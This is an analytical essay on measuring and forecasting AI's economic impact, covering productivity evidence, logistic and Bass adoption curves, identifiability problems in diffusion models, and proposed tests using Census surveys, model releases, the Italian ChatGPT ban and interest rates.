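Software is where AI should show results first, because programmers took it up early and can use it for much of their work. At a Federal Reserve conference in November 2026, Max Levchin, who runs the lending company Affirm, said that AI had made its engineers five times as productive and cut the cost of developing new features by 80 percent (Brown 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*). These two figures are the same claim, since an 80 percent cut in cost means five times as much output for the same money.

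A company that writes code five times as fast will release fewer than five times as many products, because coding is only part of the work. If coding takes 40 percent of the work of a release, and design, testing and approval take the rest, the total work falls by 32 percent, which is enough for about 47 percent more releases. The increase also depends on whether customers want more products.

New businesses follow a similar pattern. Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe told the conference that twice as many were launching on its platform each week as a year earlier. Stripe may have won customers from rivals, so this is weak evidence by itself, but Esposito and Zhang cite two studies that also link AI to more start-ups. One found that the number of new firms rose by more than 10 percent in industries where AI can help most with founding a company, and the other found a rise of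 about 20 percent in industries more exposed to AI. Up to the first quarter of 2026, however, new establishments had not added more jobs in industries exposed to language models than in similar industries.

Profits are hard to interpret because successful firms adopt more. In Chatterji and colleagues' data, the public companies that used ChatGPT most intensively had higher revenue and market value per employee. But the researchers also found that companies with higher revenue per employee before adoption were more likely to adopt. The comparison of S&P 500 firms has the same problem.

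Managers tend to estimate larger gains from AI than their firms' accounts show. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at American firms, who reported that AI had raised productivity and expected larger gains, especially in finance and highly skilled services. The measured gains were smaller than the perceived ones, and seemed to come more from new products and higher demand than from cutting costs. The delay that the productivity J-curve predicts may explain some of the difference, but managers who have just paid for a system also have a reason to judge it favourably.

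Carollo and colleagues, who completed most of their analysis in June 2026, find that AI's effect on productivity across the whole economy still appears small. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly from causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects eventually. The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, is more optimistic about the present. He had written that gains seen in individual studies were not yet visible in national statistics, but changed his view in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the figures. A revision can show that productivity grew faster than statisticians had thought, but not that AI was the reason, so Carollo and colleagues' point about timing seems stronger.

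The formula that Korinek and colleagues use suggests how small the effect should be at this stage. With their estimates for mid-2026, AI was involved in 1.4 percent of work and the gain per use was between 0.30 and 0.45:

0.6 × 0.014 × 0.30 = 0.0025 and 0.6 × 0.014 × 0.45 = 0.0038

Under Korinek and colleagues' assumptions, productivity would be 0.25 to 0.4 percent higher than without AI. That is about 0.1 percentage points a year over the three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared, too little to distinguish from the ordinary ups and downs of productivity growth. For AI to explain most of the recent pickup in that growth, people would have to use it far more, or gain far more from each use, than Korinek and colleagues assume.

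Economists at the November conference took a similar view. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026) included a panel with the economists Nick Bloom, Jonathan Levin and Cecilia Rouse and the computer scientist Dan Huttenlocher. According to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026), economists told the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, that the pace of AI adoption depends more on firms than on the technology, and that use is "wide but shallow". They also warned of a possible future "China shock" for office workers, similar to the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports. Reuters, in *US Fed's Warsh says emerging technologies to have 'significant impact'*, described much of the day's conversation as speculative.

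The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who co-leads the Fed's task force on jobs and productivity, argued at the conference that regulation and weak competition would keep AI from transforming health care, education and housing. Erik Wexler, who runs the hospital group Providence, described a use that had already got past those barriers, software that transcribes appointments and was saving some of its physicians two to four hours of paperwork a day. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that some estimates of AI's benefits assume that people put all the time they save to productive use. Providence's physicians would raise the output of health care if they saw more patients in those hours. Going home on time instead would make them better off but wouldn't change a productivity statistic based on the number of patients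 treated.

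## Why can early data fit several models at once?

Models that predict very different final levels of AI adoption can predict almost the same early growth. The Census Bureau's record of AI use by American firms begins in September 2023, and the Bureau changed its question about two years later. That leaves about three years of data, probably from the lower part of the curve, for estimating where adoption will level off.

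### Two ceilings

Suppose that 2 percent of firms use AI today and that adoption follows a logistic curve with an initial growth parameter of 0.5 a year. In one version, adoption levels off at 30 percent of firms, and in another at 90 percent. The last column of the table shows a third version, with the 30 percent ceiling and slightly faster growth.

| Years from now | Ceiling 30%, growth 0.50 | Ceiling 90%, growth 0.50 | Ceiling 30%, growth 0.54 |
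|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 4 | 10.4% | 12.9% | 11.5% |
| 6 | 17.7% | 28.2% | 19.4% |
| 10 | 27.4% | 69.4% | 28.2% |

After two years, the first two curves are less than 0.4 percentage points apart. A random survey of 1,000 firms would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points at that level, and shrinking the margin to the size of the gap would take about 14,000 firms. After six years the gap is more than 10 points, which almost any survey could detect.

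The problem is worse in practice because a forecaster has to estimate the growth parameter from the same data. Changing the low-ceiling curve's growth parameter by 8 percent, to 0.54, keeps it within 0.03 points of the high-ceiling curve for the first two years, even though the ceilings differ by a factor of three.

Logistic growth is nearly exponential while use is far below the ceiling, whatever the ceiling is. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* demonstrates this with simulated clusters of growing cells. A logistic fit to 22 measurements from the first five days showed only that the final size was larger than the sizes already observed. Similarly, early adoption data can show that the ceiling is above current use, but not how far above.

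The first months of data from the Census Bureau's new question fit more than one model. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Those figures fit a ceiling just above 20 percent, but they also fit a logistic curve heading for 100 percent, since one as steep as the old series would have gained only about 3 points in five months. The 24 percent reported for October 2026 makes the low ceiling implausible, but a ceiling of 40 percent would still fit.

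Korinek and colleagues' scenarios are just as hard to tell apart at this stage. By the start of 2027, AI's share of all work is 1.6 percent in their modest scenario, 2.0 percent in the substantial one and 2.6 percent in the extreme one. Their starting estimate of 1.4 percent could easily be wrong by more than those differences. They therefore think AI may have had little visible effect on the labour market so far either because its effects will stay small or because the economy is at the very beginning of a more extreme change.

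### More data or different data

A model is identifiable if the available data can determine its parameters. *Structural and practical identifiability of contrast transport models for DCE-MRI*, a paper on medical imaging, describes two ways this can fail. The example of the two ceilings is a failure of practical identifiability, which longer or more accurate records can fix. In a failure of structural identifiability, different parameter values lead to exactly the same predictions, so more data of the same kind don't help, even if they are error-free.

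Korinek and colleagues' measures of reach and use, m and d, have the second problem, because only their product affects the model's results. An m of 0.28 with a d of 0.05 gives the same 1.4 percent of work as their estimates of 0.14 and 0.10, so no one could separate m from d even with a perfect record of the economy.

Tracking the product of m and d over time may not be enough to tell them apart. If each follows a logistic curve, a long and accurate record might show that one rises quickly and the other slowly, but not which is which, because the product stays the same if the two swap growth paths. A fast rise in reach with slow adoption would look the same as a slow rise in reach with fast adoption.

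The steepness of an adoption curve can also have more than one explanation. Falling costs can produce the same steepness as imitation, and a fast fall in costs can produce the same steepness as a slow one if the benefits vary more between firms. To separate these explanations, an analyst would need a record of prices, a survey of what firms expect to save, and evidence on whether firms adopt after their neighbours do.

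Researchers can fix a structural failure by measuring something else as well. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to statistical methods for biologists, describes a laboratory population of algae that had stopped growing. The researchers couldn't tell from the total count whether the cells had stopped dividing or new cells were replacing dead ones. By also counting dead cells, they estimated that 2.5 to 5 percent died each day and that new cells were replacing them. Similarly, AI adoption could plateau because no more firms are starting to use AI, or because as many are stopping as starting. A survey that returned to the same firms could count how many had started and how many had stopped.

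Some of the measurements needed to separate m from d already exist. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026) used extra questions in the Census survey to measure adoption by firms, by business functions within firms, and by workers' tasks. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 57 percent of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer functions, which is evidence about the depth of use. Measuring reach would require testing AI systems on a representative sample of work tasks, including tasks for which hardly anyone uses AI. Dividing an estimate of AI's share of all work by the resulting estimate of m would then give d.

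### How far off early forecasts have been

Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, fitted the Bass model to data on twelve innovations, then refitted it as they added later observations. Each time observed adoption rose by 10 percent, the estimated ceiling, or eventual number of adopters, rose by about 5 percent. The estimate of q, the coefficient of imitation, fell by about 10 percent, and the estimate of p, the coefficient of innovation, rose by about 15 percent. If this pattern continued while adoption doubled, the estimated ceiling would grow by about 40 percent and q would fall by more than half, although the model treats both as constants.

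One possible explanation is that the innovations didn't follow a Bass curve. To check this, Van den Bulte and Lilien simulated data for which the Bass model was correct, and found changes of about the same size. Under conditions typical of marketing, the estimates of the ceiling and p could be 20 percent too low, and the estimate of q 30 percent too high. The size of the bias depended on how noisy the data were, how many observations there were, and how far adoption still was from its ceiling. AI data have few observations, adoption is still far from its ceiling, and the data may also be noisy. A forecaster who fits a Bass curve to them may therefore conclude that AI is spreading rapidly towards a low ceiling, when it is spreading more slowly towards a higher one.

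In *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, Bemmaor and Lee (2002) found that the estimates could drift in opposite directions, depending on which way the adoption curve was skewed. They used a more general model that includes the Bass model as a special case and allows for differences in people's propensity to buy. Adding 20 percent to every estimated ceiling therefore wouldn't solve the problem. A forecaster would have to know the skew to choose the right correction, and the skew is hard to estimate from the early part of the curve.

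*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) gives the best-known figures for the error in fitting a logistic curve. Debecker and Modis fitted about 35,000 curves to simulated data with random noise, varying the amount of noise and the part of the curve that the data covered. Their rule of thumb is that the estimated ceiling will be within 20 percent of the true one, with 90 percent confidence, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent.

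The rule is hard to apply to AI because nobody knows whether the data cover half of the curve. If 24 percent of firms is half of eventual adoption, the ceiling is 48 percent. If the ceiling is 90 percent, the data cover only about a quarter of the curve, and the rule doesn't apply. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* similarly concludes that good estimates for solar panels are possible only once growth has passed its peak. By then, much of the change people wanted to forecast has already happened.

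Experienced forecasters do only a little better. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, warns that all fitting programs tend to underestimate the ceiling. To correct for this, he fits the curve several times with different weights on the data points, and keeps the fit with the highest ceiling that still seems reasonable. Even so, after ten years his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low. Modis replies, fairly, that this was within the expected margin of error. But that margin applies only if the process keeps following one logistic curve, and his correction depends on the forecaster's judgement of what is reasonable.

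### When the ceiling moves

Adoption can slow and then speed up again because a better generation of AI raises the ceiling. A temporary slowdown under a fixed ceiling could produce the same pattern, and so could a single process whose curve has an unusual shape.

Plant scientists met this problem when studying a sugarcane disease that spreads in two bursts. Hau, Amorim and Bergamin Filho (1993) fitted ten functions to data from its epidemics. Four were sums of two simple curves, one for each burst, and the other six were single curves with extra parameters. All ten fitted the data closely. A good fit for Barr's three-wave model of AI would therefore be weak evidence that adoption comes in three waves.

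A single logistic curve can also look as if its ceiling has moved. Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* fits two connected straight lines to the Census series under the old question, joined at the point that best fits the data. Growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024, a break that Poleg calls exploratory. The early part of any logistic curve gets steeper, so growth can accelerate without better AI models. A curve with a fixed ceiling of 100 percent, drawn through the first and last points of that series, would have grown by about 2.3 points a year before that date and 3.7 points after it, which accounts for almost half of the acceleration. A higher ceiling might explain the rest, but so might noise, because searching for the best-fitting break tends to pick a point where chance has exaggerated the change in growth.

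Researchers could measure the ceiling more directly by testing AI systems from different years on the same set of work tasks. If the systems became able to do many more of these tasks shortly before adoption sped up, a higher ceiling would be a more plausible cause. Surveys of what people use AI for would also help, because a higher ceiling should lead people to use AI for tasks nobody used it for before, while ordinary diffusion brings new users to existing uses.

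### When the question changes

The Census Bureau's broader question added about 7 points to measured adoption in late 2025. A forecaster who ignored the change might draw a logistic curve, with a ceiling of 100 percent, from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 24 percent in October 2026. The curve's steepness would be 0.68 a year, compared with about 0.5 using data from either version of the question alone. Adoption would then take 6.4 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of firms, instead of about nine.

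Multiplying the old figures by 1.7, the ratio of the two answers when the question changed, would correct them only if that ratio also held in earlier years, which it may not have. For example, if firms tend to use AI in marketing first and in production later, the ratio would have been higher in 2023 than in 2025, and the corrected series would show too little adoption in its early years.

European data confirm that the ratio can vary a great deal. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), the share of European firms that use AI for any purpose is on average five times the share that use it in production. In October 2025, 10 percent of American firms used AI in production. If the European relationship held in the United States, about 45 percent would have used it for any purpose, but only 17 percent said they did in response to the new Census question.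 Part of the difference may arise because the European survey lists eight specific technologies, while the American one asks a single general question.

The wording also affected the debate about how fast AI was spreading. Several early papers took the low Census figures as evidence that firms were adopting AI slowly even as their workers adopted it quickly. The St. Louis Fed economists conclude that the narrow question created most of this apparent gap. If the Bureau asked a random part of its sample the old question and the rest the new one for a few rounds, analysts could compare the answers and see whether the ratio between them is changing.

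### When a curve can bend to fit any history

Modellers can respond to a poor fit by choosing a more flexible curve. The Weibull curve, one of the alternatives that Langrené and colleagues describe, has a parameter that sets its shape. If the parameter is above 1, adoption follows an S-shape; if it is 1 or less, adoption slows down from the first day. A curve like this fits more histories than the logistic does, but it can also fit accidents in the data, such as an unusually low survey result, and carry them into the forecast.

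*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) shows that a close fit can be weak evidence for a model. It compares five growth curves with a series of twelve points. All five curves start at 10,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and reach a billion in 2050, so they differ only in the path between those dates.

| Curve | Parameters that set its shape | Typical error (logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0 | 1.977 |
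| Logistic | 1 | 0.465 |
| Gompertz | 1 | 0.194 |
| The paper's own model, simple version | 2 | 0.092 |
| The paper's own model, general version | 3 | 0.032 |

The most flexible curve fits best, and it also gets the best result on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters. But the timing of the twelve points comes from a scenario by the bank Morgan Stanley, not from observations of robots, so the comparison shows which equation best imitates the bank's forecast. The penalty offers little protection here, because it treats the points as independent evidence when they all come from one smooth scenario. The paper acknowledges that the points are not independent, and that the decisive test will be yearly counts of robots in use.

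When Van den Bulte and Lilien added free parameters to their models of real data on six innovations, the estimates changed more as new observations came in. An extra parameter can help if outside evidence supports it, such as price records showing when AI became cheaper. Without such evidence, a modeller can fit each curve to the data up to a certain date, fix its parameters, and see how well it predicts later observations. A curve that merely followed the noise in the earlier data would usually predict them less accurately than a simpler curve. This test is still weak if the later observations also come from the early part of the curve, where curves with ceilings of 30 percent and 90 percent predict nearly the same values.

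## Which observations would confirm or refute each kind of model?

Curves with very different ceilings can predict almost the same adoption for several years, so waiting for the next survey is a slow way to choose between them. Researchers can learn more from events for which rival models make different short-term predictions, such as a price cut, a ban or the release of a much better AI system.

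### Rules for a fair test

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the ban later that month. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used hourly records of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by around 50 percent in the first two working days and then recovered. A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used daily records of more than 36,000 users. The new paper reported that the ban had no systematic effect on the total output of experienced programmers, and that less experienced ones were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days.

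The second analysis deserves more trust because it covers more people and includes checks on several of its assumptions. But the reversal shows how much a result can depend on the choice of sample and measure. Researchers who make these choices after seeing the data may unintentionally pick whatever suits their theory. They can guard against this by publishing in advance the measure, the date, the rival models, the scoring rule and the result that would count as failure.

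The Census Bureau's survey of firms could test models that assume different ceilings on adoption. It put adoption at 17 percent in November 2025 and 24 percent in October 2026. A logistic curve through those figures with a ceiling of 40 percent reaches 31 percent in October 2027 and 35 percent a year later. With a ceiling of 100 percent, the curve reaches 34 and then 45 percent. Survey error could hide the three-point gap in 2027, so October 2028 is the better date for the test. A result well above 40 percent would refute the lower ceiling, and a result near 35 percent would count heavily against the higher one.

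Someone who believed in the lower ceiling could still defend that estimate by claiming that better AI had raised the ceiling. To rule out this defense, they would have to say in advance what would show that the ceiling had moved, such as a rise in the share of a fixed set of work tasks that AI systems can complete.

Forecasters should also attach probabilities to their predictions. One common scoring rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while one who said 50 percent scores 0.25 either way.

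The data also have to be new. Korinek and colleagues used surveys of firms to choose the starting point of their scenarios, so agreement with those surveys doesn't test the scenarios.

The table sets out five tests and what each pair of rival models predicts.

| Test | Prediction of one model | Prediction of its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Give AI to some firms, chosen at random | Imitation: nearby firms adopt sooner | Benefit threshold: nearby firms adopt no sooner, but a lower price or better AI brings in new users |
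| Release a much better model, and look at tasks AI has long done well | Limited by capability: total use jumps, and use is already high for the old tasks | Limited by absorption: total use stays on trend, and use is still low for many old tasks |
| Enlarge the backlog of work that firms could reorganise around AI | Proportional absorption: firms reorganise more work each year | Fixed capacity: firms reorganise the same amount, and the rest waits longer |
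| Let AI do more of the work of AI research | Strong feedback: research keeps speeding up without extra staff or chips | Weak feedback: progress speeds up only for a while, or only keeps its old pace |
| Interrupt access to AI for a long time, then restore it | Hysteresis: use can stay low | No hysteresis: use returns to its earlier path |

### Do firms copy each other?

Firms in the same town often adopt AI at about the same time, but that is weak evidence that they copy each other, because they may do similar work or have met the same salesperson. An experimenter could separate these explanations by choosing some business associations at random and giving AI to a few of their members.

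Suppose that 10 percent of firms already use AI, and that free subscriptions raise this to 20 percent in the chosen associations. If firms adopt purely by copying, with a q of 0.4 a year, firms without AI would at first adopt at a rate of about 4 percent a year in an ordinary association and 8 percent in a chosen one. If each firm weighs only its own costs and benefits, the two rates would be the same. About 550 such firms in each kind of association would usually be enough to detect the difference, but the experiment would need more if members of an association tend to behave alike.

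Even a clear difference would not show whether firms adopt because their neighbours have or because their neighbours' experience has taught them how much AI would save. To test this, the experimenter could send other associations a report of early users' results without giving anyone a subscription. If the report raised adoption as much as the subscriptions did, information would be the more likely explanation.

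Testing the benefit threshold requires a change in price or quality while everything else stays the same. Some of the best data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which apps and programmers send requests to hundreds of AI models. *State of AI* (2026) examines how use relates to cost across 100 trillion tokens of this traffic. Comparing cheap and expensive models can mislead, because the expensive ones are often better. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, points out that measuring how people respond to price requires price changes within a single model, and that they may respond differently to a brief discount than to a lasting one.

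### Does use jump when a better model appears?

If limited capability holds adoption back, total use should rise soon after a much better model comes out. Fradkin tracked daily use on OpenRouter around three releases in early 2025. Use of each new model jumped and then steadied within a few weeks.

A jump in the use of one model doesn't mean people are using more AI. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell while use of the rival models in the comparison hardly changed, so part of the jump came from existing users who switched. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, none of the comparable models lost use, which suggests the new model expanded the market. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and cheap but didn't lead on tests of capability, so lower cost could explain its success at least as well as greater capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro also seemed to expand the market, but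 developers could use the first version for free, within limits.

Fradkin states the two assumptions his reading depends on. The first is that nothing else of similar importance happens at the same time, such as a large app joining OpenRouter. The second is that the release does not draw people to OpenRouter from elsewhere. If it did, the data would show people switching suppliers rather than an increase in use.

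The market's rapid growth also makes jumps in use hard to see. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that weekly use of OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026, an average of about 30 percent a month. A release that added 10 percent would barely show in the total. Market shares cannot replace the totals, because the share of closed models from the four largest American laboratories fell from 64 to 23 percent over that period even though their use grew almost fortyfold.

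Researchers can remove the common trend by comparing people a release affects with people it doesn't. In June 2021, GitHub launched a preview of Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, and endorsed it for five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) compares these languages with seven others, such as Java and C++. A holiday or a slump in the software industry would probably affect both groups, so a difference between them is more likely to come from Copilot. The paper studies productivity, but the same design could test whether use rises faster where AI has improved. The preview is poorly suited to that test because GitHub restricted access, and most users were probably selected volunteers and employees of GitHub or Microsoft.

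Newer records are much more detailed. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, adds a line to each change it saves, naming Claude as co-author and identifying the model used. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) collected almost 7.8 million of these changes by 185,517 people over 13 months. A researcher could count how many of these people first used the agent in the weeks after each release, and separately measure how much more work existing users gave it.

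### Is use still low where AI has long been good enough?

A jump in AI use after a release shows only that some people were waiting for a better model. To find out whether others are slow to adopt what AI can already do, researchers need to study tasks it has done well for years. They could run old models on each task to find out when AI first did it reliably.

If absorption is proportional with a time constant of five years, people would use AI for 18 percent of the instances of a task one year after AI became good enough to do it, 45 percent after three years and 63 percent after five. If capability were the only limit, use would be high at all three points. Low use for tasks that AI had been good enough to do for years would favour absorption limits, as long as the researchers had checked that AI was also cheap and reliable enough for the people who weren't using it. They would need to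 check reliability because a model can pass a test on sample contracts and still make errors that a law firm can't accept.

*Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) provides some evidence that earlier reorganisation helps firms take up AI. It estimates that a 10-point higher share of remote work in a job raises the share of hiring that calls for generative AI skills by about 0.7 points. The comparison controls for firm and occupation, so firms that hire more programmers can't explain the result. If capability were the only limit, how people had previously organised their work would make little difference. However, a firm that advertises for AI skills may not yet use AI much.

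### Does reorganisation keep up with the backlog?

Suppose a hospital group could improve 100 of its procedures with AI and reworks 20 a year. A better AI model then raises the backlog to 200. Under proportional absorption, the group would start reworking 40 a year. With fixed capacity, it would still rework 20, and the last procedure would wait ten years instead of five.

Researchers would need to count reorganised procedures as well as users for this test. Chatterji and colleagues recommend linking companies' records of AI use to measures of output and organisational change, because adoption is only the first step in deployment. Researchers would also need to record how many people work on the reorganisation and how long each procedure takes them. If the group doubled its staff for this work, or AI halved the time per procedure, a fixed limit could look like the proportional rule. Firms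 with small backlogs are of little use here because they may never have reached their limit.

Retraining offers another way to tell the rules apart. In *Too Old to Adjust*, Levy Yeyati makes six predictions for comparisons between countries and explains how to measure them. One is that the faster adoption is, the more heavily permanent exit from the labour force falls on older workers. He would count an exit as permanent if someone had been out of the labour force for at least 24 months after a routine job, excluding people who had retired at the statutory age.

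These predictions mostly concern the harm from fast adoption, so they could hold whether or not training centres have a fixed capacity. The same employment records could test whether capacity is fixed. If the number of people waiting to retrain doubles, the number who find new jobs each year should also double under the proportional rule, but stay the same if training places are the limit. Levy Yeyati's proposed measures of adoption speed are less promising. One is the slope of fitted S-curves, which is hard to estimate accurately from early data.

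### Does AI speed up research for good?

According to Sarma and colleagues, the share of AI research that AI performs is the most direct evidence on whether capability will accelerate. The main reason for caution, which they also give, is that developers may need more automation just to maintain their present pace as research gets harder. Their suggested warning sign, that AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, therefore measures how much of the work AI does rather than how much progress results.

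A test should measure results, such as the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance, relative to the staff developers hire and the chips they buy. If the computing power needed keeps falling faster while staff and chips grow at a constant rate, the research loop is becoming stronger. The loop may be contributing nothing if the faster fall comes only from developers buying more chips.

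The measurements would have to continue through several generations of models, because a tool that doubled researchers' productivity once would speed up progress only temporarily. As the remaining problems got harder, progress would gradually slow to its old rate. A shortage of chips could be even more informative. If the supply of chips and researchers stopped growing, a research loop below the self-sustaining threshold would gradually slow down, while one above it would keep accelerating.

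Researchers' own impressions are a poor measure of whether AI helps them. Sarma and colleagues note that programmers in the 2025 experiment by Becker and his colleagues believed AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had actually made them 19 percent slower. If laboratories compare research teams that use different models, the people judging the results shouldn't know which team used which model. Sarma and colleagues suggest that laboratories share internal data, such as logs of their code, through a trusted consortium.

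### What happens when people lose access?

If AI use erodes skills, people who lose access should do worse than they did before they first used it. If adoption has two stable levels, a long enough interruption could keep use low after access returns. A quick return to AI after a few days without it fits all the models, since people may go back simply because AI is better.

Studies of the Italian ban disagree about who was affected. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that novices' productivity on GitHub fell by 15.2 percent and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. More experienced users showed no significant change. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced programmers produced more. They compared only four working days on either side of the ban, so novices may have written more code themselves at first and got stuck later. Differences in how the two studies measure output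 could also explain the disagreement.

The incomplete recovery in *Beyond Code* is weak evidence of lost skills, even though it resembles hysteresis. ChatGPT was only about four months old when the ban began, so few people had used it long enough to forget much. Novices also had less skill to lose than experts. A disrupted routine is at least as plausible an explanation.

The ban also left programmers free to use Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative signs that Italians used virtual private networks to get around it. The estimates therefore measure the effect of losing one product when close substitutes were available. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review, notes that natural experiments are more realistic than controlled ones, but that researchers often lack data on how well people did each task. Diaries could fill part of this gap. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily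 Unavailable!* (2026) uses them to study knowledge workers who have to do without language models.

A stronger test would measure people's unaided work before they start using AI, after a year of use, and again after several weeks without it. The first two measurements would show how much skill had faded, and the third would show how quickly it came back. The third is needed because the speed of relearning sets the threshold for return in Lambiotte's model.

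Companies may find it harder than individuals do to go back to working without AI. A firm that replaced its translators with AI can't immediately return to its old method if the price doubles, because the translators have left. Researchers could follow firms after a large price rise or the closure of a product, and record whether they rebuild the old process, switch suppliers or stop doing the work.

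### A test for mid-2027

Korinek and colleagues' scenarios run to the start of 2030, but their equations also give values for earlier dates. In the substantial scenario, the diffusion share rises from 10 percent in mid-2026 to 40 percent three and a half years later. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, the ratio of work done with AI to work done without it grows by a constant factor each year. Over this period the ratio rises sixfold, from 1/9 to 2/3, so it grows by a factor of 1.67 a year. By mid-2027 it is about 0.185, which gives a diffusion share of 15.6 percent.

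The table gives the results for all three scenarios. It also shows how they change if the true diffusion share in mid-2026 was 7 or 13 percent and the value for 2030 stays the same.

| Scenario | Diffusion share in mid-2027, from a start of 7% | From a start of 10% | From a start of 13% | AI's share of all work in mid-2027, from a start of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 9.6% | 12.3% | 14.8% | 1.9% |
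| Substantial | 12.3% | 15.6% | 18.6% | 2.8% |
| Extreme | 15.0% | 18.9% | 22.4% | 4.5% |

A survey that put the diffusion share at 15 percent would not show which scenario is correct. The result would fit the substantial scenario if the share had started at 10 percent, the modest one if it had started at 13, and the extreme one if it had started at 7. Nobody can rule out 13 or 7, because the 10 percent estimate rests on Korinek and colleagues' judgement about how much to lower the survey figures for firms.

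Growth in the diffusion share distinguishes the scenarios better than its level does. Over the year to mid-2027, the share rises by 14 to 37 percent in the modest scenario, depending on where it started, by 43 to 76 percent in the substantial one and by 72 to 115 percent in the extreme one. These ranges hardly overlap. A survey that always overstates use by half would still measure growth correctly, provided that its questions and method stayed the same.

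AI's share of all work is easier to measure than the diffusion share, because nobody has to work out what AI could have done. It starts at 1.4 percent in the paper and grows 1.4-fold in the modest scenario, doubles in the substantial one and grows 3.2-fold in the extreme one. For a fair test, researchers could set thresholds in advance. Growth of 1.2-fold to 1.65-fold would favour the modest scenario, 1.65-fold to 2.5-fold the substantial one, and 2.5-fold to 4-fold the extreme one. Growth outside these ranges would count against all three.

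The strength of the evidence from such a test depends on how accurate the surveys are. Suppose they measure an exact doubling. If measured growth is typically off by about 20 percent, that result would be about six times as probable under the substantial scenario as under the modest one. If measured growth is typically off by 40 percent, the result would be only 1.6 times as probable, which is very weak evidence for the substantial scenario.

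In May 2026, Bick and colleagues asked American workers about their use of AI for particular tasks, so repeating the survey in May 2027 would cover almost the right period. The new survey would also have to ask how much of each task workers do with AI, to detect growth among those who already use it. Even a perfect result wouldn't distinguish the effects of better AI from those of wider use.

### Signs of accelerating growth

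Some economists test for transformative AI in the economy as a whole. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, built a model in which improvements in computing eventually make growth accelerate sharply. This acceleration depends critically on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, such as labour. Better computers keep raising output if the technology replaces these inputs easily; otherwise, the scarce inputs hold growth back.

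Nordhaus derived six indicators that an acceleration was near. For example, productivity growth should be rising and capital's share of income should be heading towards 100 percent. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* notes that productivity growth was slowing. According to Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, the best estimates for four of the six had the opposite sign to the theory's prediction. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

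These tests are better at detecting an acceleration that has begun than at ruling one out. In one of Nordhaus's simulations, machines become 10 percent more productive each year and replace labour fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25. If the stock of machines stayed the same, the ratio of capital's income to labour's would grow by only 2 percent a year, and capital's share would take about 35 years to rise from 40 to 57 percent. Investment in more machines would shorten that time, but an economy on its way to a singularity could still look almost normal in its early years.

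A fall in labour's share of income would be much easier to detect in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where the share drops from 60 to 45 percent by 2030. In their modest scenario it drops by only 0.6 percentage points, which ordinary fluctuations could hide. Stable income shares over the next few years would be strong evidence against the extreme scenario but little evidence for or against the modest one.

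### What interest rates can reveal

Financial markets might register transformative AI before it arrives. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes up interest rates. People who expect AI to kill them also have less reason to save. In a standard model, the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, is roughly

real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth of consumption + yearly risk of extinction

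where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. Either transformative AI was unlikely within that time, they argued, or markets were badly underestimating it. They developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth had not shown up in interest rates, in an interview for the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

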